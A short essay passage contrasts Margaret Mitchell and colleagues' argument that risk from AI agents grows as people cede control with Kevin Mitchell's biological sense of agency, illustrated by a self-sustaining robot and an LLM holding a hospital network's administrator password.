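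Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher at Hugging Face (not to be confused with Kevin Mitchell), and three colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people grow as users cede more control to a system. They use "autonomy" to mean how much control people have given up, so a system can have it without being alive or having reasons of its own.

The two senses of agency can rank the same systems in opposite order. A robot that feeds and repairs itself inside a locked pen might be an agent in Kevin Mitchell's sense, but its keepers would have given up very little control to it. An LLM with the administrator password to a hospital's network would be riskier than the robot by Margaret Mitchell's argument, even though it might have no stake in anything.
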